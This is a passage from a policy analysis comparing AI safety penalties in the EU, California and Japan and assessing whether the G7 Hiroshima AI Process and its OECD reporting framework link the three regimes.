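Consider a developer of advanced general-purpose models that has a yearly worldwide turnover of €20 billion and fails to carry out its safety duties.

The EU's maximum fine for such developers is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if turnover is below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, regardless of the company's size. Japan's current Act sets no fines.

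The working group's outline gave no maximum for Japan, and neither Jiji's report on the bill nor the summary of Kyodo's report mentions one. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, is a weaker source but the only one with a figure. It reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses that disobey orders, and up to a year in prison for individuals. The bill's final numbers could differ.

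| | What a company is punished for | Maximum fine at €20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking a duty | €600 million |
| California, SB 53 | Breaking a duty | $1 million per violation |
| Japan, present Act | Nothing | None |
| Japan, proposal | Breaking a reporting duty or defying an order | 100 million yen (about $628,000), as Faisal reports |

The EU maximum equals about eleven days of this company's turnover, roughly a thousand times the reported Japanese maximum, which equals about a quarter of an hour. Japan's maximum would be close to California's and about thirty times South Korea's. Actual fines could be far lower in each case.

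The difference is larger than the table shows, because different events trigger a fine. In the EU, a developer risks a fine as soon as it breaches its duty. Under the Japanese proposal, a developer with inadequate safeguards could ignore a recommendation, comply at the last moment with the order that follows, and pay no fine. Companies would find this more predictable, and officials would eventually get the safeguards. But this is a weakness in a law about disasters, because a provider has little financial reason to act before the government notices the problem.

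A fine of 100 million yen would hardly influence a company of this size. Inspections of company premises, public naming and possible prison terms for individuals, which Faisal also lists, might. The legal order itself also matters, since a large company with Japanese customers can't easily be seen to defy one. But a fine of 100 million yen could ruin a small Japanese start-up. The Diet avoided this imbalance in the privacy revision of July 2026, which ties the new penalty to a company's illegal profit, as Tuoi Tre News reported.

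### What the amendment leaves open

Much depends on where the government sets the capability threshold, and the working group has not proposed a number. At the first meeting, a member argued that training computation, the measure used in the EU and California, will keep falling, and that Japan should also measure what models can do. The group wants the AI Safety Institute to have a larger role but has not said how large. It is also inclined to exempt companies that only build someone else's model into their products, reasoning that the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

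The proposal is harder to enforce abroad. It covers foreign providers, but Japan has little means of enforcing an order against a company with no staff or assets in the country. Members of the working group feared that domestic companies would then bear most of the burden. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer of language models, made the same complaint at the hearing and asked for rules that are equally effective wherever a provider or its servers are located. If only Japanese companies had to comply, they would be at a disadvantage in their own market.

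Members also raised the problem of open-weight models by unknown developers. Anyone can download and run such models, but the state may have no provider to send an order to.

Outside the specified risks, Japan still relies on requests. In August 2026 the government urged AI companies to disclose how they collect training data, so that owners of copyrights and other intellectual property could see how their work is used. Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement* describes the rules as not legally binding. The rules also cover overseas companies that offer AI in Japan, according to The Japan Times' *Government urges AI firms to disclose learning data* (2026). A foreign developer that declines would face no penalty under these rules. The bill as outlined in November would not change that, because copyright is not among the risks it specifies.

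In early December 2026 the bill was still an outline. The government wants to submit it to the Diet soon, which according to Faisal means the 2027 ordinary session. Until it passes, officials whose requests under Article 16 are refused can do little more than ask again.

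## Does the Hiroshima AI Process connect the three systems?

The Hiroshima AI Process gives companies in Japan, the EU and the United States the same list of good practices for advanced AI and the same questionnaire about how they follow it. This makes it somewhat easier to compare companies across borders. But it doesn't let a company meet its legal duties in one jurisdiction by complying with another's law, and none of the three governments has agreed to accept a Hiroshima report in place of a filing that its own law requires.

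### From a summit to a questionnaire

G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their summit in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared. On 30 October they agreed on eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct that turns each principle into an action for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test their systems for risks, watch for misuse after release, publish what the systems can and can't do, and share information about incidents. They should also publish their governance policies, secure their systems against attack and help users recognise AI-generated content. The last four actions concern safety research, global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

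The code applies to "the most advanced AI systems" but sets no threshold for them. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, think the G7 left the term open so that it could keep up with the technology.

In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers combined these texts into a "Comprehensive Policy Framework". It adds a twelfth principle, on responsible use, and addresses the principles to everyone who works with AI. It also includes joint projects, for example on labelling AI-generated content, and a background study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

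Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group on 2 May 2024, with 49 countries and regions as members. It had grown to 70 by August 2026, according to *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). Members support the spirit of the process but don't have to change their laws.

At first nobody could tell which companies followed the code. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains that in March 2024 the G7, under Italy's presidency, promised to monitor the code's voluntary use and then asked the OECD to work out how. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, launched it on 7 February 2025. The first version had 39 questions in seven sections. Answering is voluntary, and the OECD publishes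 organisations' answers in full.

### Japan's method, carried abroad

The Hiroshima process works between countries much as Japan's policy works between ministries. Each government keeps its own rules, and a voluntary code covers what they have in common. The University of Tokyo's *HAIP Handbook* (2026) states the premise that each region has its own goals and approaches, and that "none is inherently superior". Habuka calls the aim "pluralistic interoperability" in his CSIS paper on agile governance.

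Japanese ministries also wrote the process's principles into the AI Guidelines for Business, so a Japanese developer that follows those guidelines already follows much of the international code. Habuka suggests in the same paper that officials could use Hiroshima reports when they investigate advanced models under the AI Promotion Act. That would save companies some work, but the reports contain only what companies choose to publish. They would be little help with the companies that, according to the government's working group, refused to cooperate with such investigations.

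The Friends Group could grow to 70 members because joining requires so little of a government, which is also a reason not to give the number much weight.

### How compatible are the rules?

Habuka and David Socol de la Osa of Hitotsubashi University make the main academic case for the process. They compared the code with policy in Canada, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States, which covers the whole G7 because France, Germany and Italy are in the EU. For each jurisdiction, they identified the documents closest to the code and noted which articles or sections dealt with each of its topics. They found a large overlap and concluded that there was "a high degree of interoperability".

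That conclusion overstates what the overlap shows. The governments worry about the same things, but one test report would not necessarily satisfy two of them. An article of the EU AI Act and a paragraph of Japanese guidance can both cover risk assessment yet call for different evidence, and only a breach of the article can lead to a fine.

According to Habuka and Socol de la Osa, companies might follow the code to prepare for later regulation or write it into contracts, courts might use it in deciding who is liable for harm, and legislators could refer to it in national law or copy its content. An earlier version of their article, published in 2024 as CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, treated the influence on companies as a fact. The 2025 version says only that the code "can" have such influence. The later wording is safer, since the article gives no example of a contract or court decision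 that relied on the code.

The two scholars saw openings for legislation in President Biden's executive order and the Japanese ruling party's 2024 plan for a law on large models, but both were gone by the time the article came out in February 2025. The remaining opening was in the EU, where they hoped the codes of practice required by the AI Act would draw on the Hiroshima code.

They concede that the code's "lack of specificity" limits its usefulness, and they propose that the G7 add:

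- a shared glossary, with criteria for deciding which systems count as "advanced";
- a list of typical risks and a way to sort systems by potential harm, perhaps based on the EU's categories;
- standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing information about incidents;
- common procedures for certification and repeated audits;
- remedies for people harmed by AI, possibly with a shift in the burden of proof;
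- limits on how governments themselves use AI.

These fixes are sensible, but several, such as sorting systems by risk, would move the code away from the Japanese approach and towards the European one. The G7 could agree on the code quickly partly because it left such disputes unresolved. It would have to resolve them to make the code precise enough to substitute for national requirements.

### Who has reported?

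The OECD's public list held 60 reports from about 44 organisations at the end of November 2026. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Canada's Cohere, as well as Japanese companies such as NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Hitachi, SoftBank and Rakuten. Of the reports, 25 date from 2025, and the other 35 use version 2.0 of the questionnaire, which the OECD launched on 28 May 2026.

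| Reports by country | First version (2025) | Version 2.0 (October–November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Other EU countries | 4 | 3 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Elsewhere | 3 | 3 |

All of the growth in participation came from France, which held the G7 presidency that year and hosted the launch of version 2.0. Participation from Japan and the United States has stayed about level. This looks more like successful recruiting by the host than a spreading norm, though the next round of reports will be a better test.

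Neither Meta nor xAI has reported, and the list contains no Chinese organisation. Meta helped to develop the questionnaire, as did the French developer Mistral AI. More than 50 organisations, including Mistral, had pledged to complete the new version, according to the OECD (2026), but fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Some may be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time.

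The list now includes organisations well outside advanced AI, such as RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea. But the OECD's eligibility rules excluded organisations in 13 Friends Group countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, from the first version.

### What do the reports contain?

The OECD's (2025) analysis of the first reports found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test for and reduce risks. This finding relies on the organisations' own accounts, which the OECD does not check before publishing.

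Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) are more critical in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a joint project of the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organisations. They read the first 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had designed or used the framework. The study finds many problems, even though Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which have all filed reports, are donors to Brookings, and one of the researchers has since moved to Amazon's cloud business.

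The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one focused on its models. Most reports did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned to do. Companies described safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates. The questionnaire was partly to blame, because many questions asked only whether an organisation did something, so a company could answer without explaining how.

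Some of the largest developers relied on links to their own policy documents and stayed vague about how those policies worked in practice, while smaller organisations more often answered directly. Bogen and colleagues nevertheless call the framework a significant advance. Writing a report can push a company to find gaps in its own procedures, and business customers can use the answers when they choose a supplier.

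The people who wrote the reports had doubts too. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at seven Japanese and four American companies for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*. Many found some questions unclear or didn't know how much detail to give. Some were writing for regulators, some for customers and some for the public.

In June 2025 the three researchers showed a sample ranking of the reports at a meeting attended by most of the interviewees, and some participants objected strongly. The researchers accept that simple rankings could drive companies away, and they suggest leaving audits to some other mechanism. They may be right about the incentives, but if the process includes no audits, a company with excellent safeguards gets little more credit than one that only writes a good report.

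Version 2.0 partly addresses this with separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI, and it also covers AI agents. These changes should make reports easier to compare, but the OECD still doesn't verify the answers, and its recognition of a report does not certify that the organisation follows the code.

### Does a Hiroshima report count in Europe?

The Hiroshima AI Process does not connect the three systems. The OECD warns that taking part does not count as compliance with any other framework. The contrast is clearest with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing that code is also voluntary, but a developer that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the EU AI Act.

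| | Hiroshima code and reports | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | Organisations that develop or use advanced AI, with no threshold | Providers of general-purpose models, with a safety chapter for those posing systemic risk |
| Who receives the safety information | The public, through the OECD | The Commission's AI Office |
| Who checks it | Nobody | The AI Office, which can demand information and evaluate models |
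| Legal effect | None | Signatories can use it to show that they meet the Act |

Mistral and xAI have not joined the Hiroshima process, but in 2025 Mistral signed the EU code and xAI signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused to sign. The prospect of enforcement may well explain why Mistral and xAI signed on to the EU code but not the Hiroshima process.

A shared code can still reduce work, because a company can reuse much of its test documentation for other purposes, and common terms make that easier. But most of the influence may come from the EU. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, noted that companies' Hiroshima reports emphasised EU legislation as a source for how they govern AI. That fits the advice from Bird & Bird's lawyers to start from EU requirements. On this evidence, the process helps companies present their EU compliance work to readers elsewhere, but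 gives them much less help in using work done elsewhere to meet EU requirements.

### Has American support survived?

The United States endorsed the process under President Biden, and formally it still does. In their declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7 digital ministers praised the revised questionnaire and welcomed further growth of the Friends Group. American representatives also took part in the ministers' online meeting on 20 October 2026, after which the French chair issued a statement listing the reporting framework among existing efforts that could help the G7 deal with risks from the most advanced models. A chair's statement is weaker evidence than a joint text because it doesn't commit the other governments.

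American companies have kept reporting as well. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce all filed again under version 2.0.

The Trump administration's support probably depends on how little the process requires. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington planned to press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new bodies to oversee AI. A voluntary questionnaire at an existing organisation is compatible with that position, but a stronger version with audits or an inspectorate might not be.

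春夏冬 argues that Japan gains when the G7 builds on existing work, since Japan can bring a framework it already has instead of competing to design a new institution. The October statement also mentioned a possible high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on advanced models. If the G7 tries to set up this group, the US response will indicate Washington's commitment better than its approval of a questionnaire.

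Companies have few uses for a Hiroshima report in the United States now that Biden's federal reporting order is no longer in force. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take account of international standards. A company could mention the Hiroshima code in that explanation, but it would still have to meet the law's other requirements.

### Should Hiroshima reports count in Japanese law?

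Japan is the most likely of the three to give the reports legal weight. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic's Japanese arm proposed at the November 2026 hearing on revising the AI Promotion Act that reporting to the Hiroshima process should count towards companies' legal reporting duties. It also wanted countries to accept one another's model evaluations and reports, so that a developer would need only one of each.

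Anthropic has filed two Hiroshima reports, so it would get credit for work it already does. But the idea is not unique to Anthropic. Some of the staff whom Ema and colleagues interviewed in 2025, before the Diet passed the Act, hoped that linking the framework to national laws would reduce duplicate reporting.

Whether the proposal would work depends on which duty the report is meant to meet. A Hiroshima report could reasonably replace a regular public account of a developer's risks and safeguards, but it would need to be updated more often, because the OECD invites updates once a year and Anthropic itself favours a risk report every six months. The framework is a poor fit for reports of serious incidents, which officials need quickly. It is also a poor fit for answering official requests, because the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential information, which may be what an investigator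 wants.

Japan would also have to decide what happens when a report is vague or false. It could specify which questions a company must answer in full and penalise false answers. The reports would then have legal force in Japan, but the EU and California would each still have to decide whether to accept them.

The working group's outline of 18 November calls for consistency with foreign rules and for avoiding duplicate filings under other laws. 日本時事新聞 reports no decision on Anthropic's proposal.
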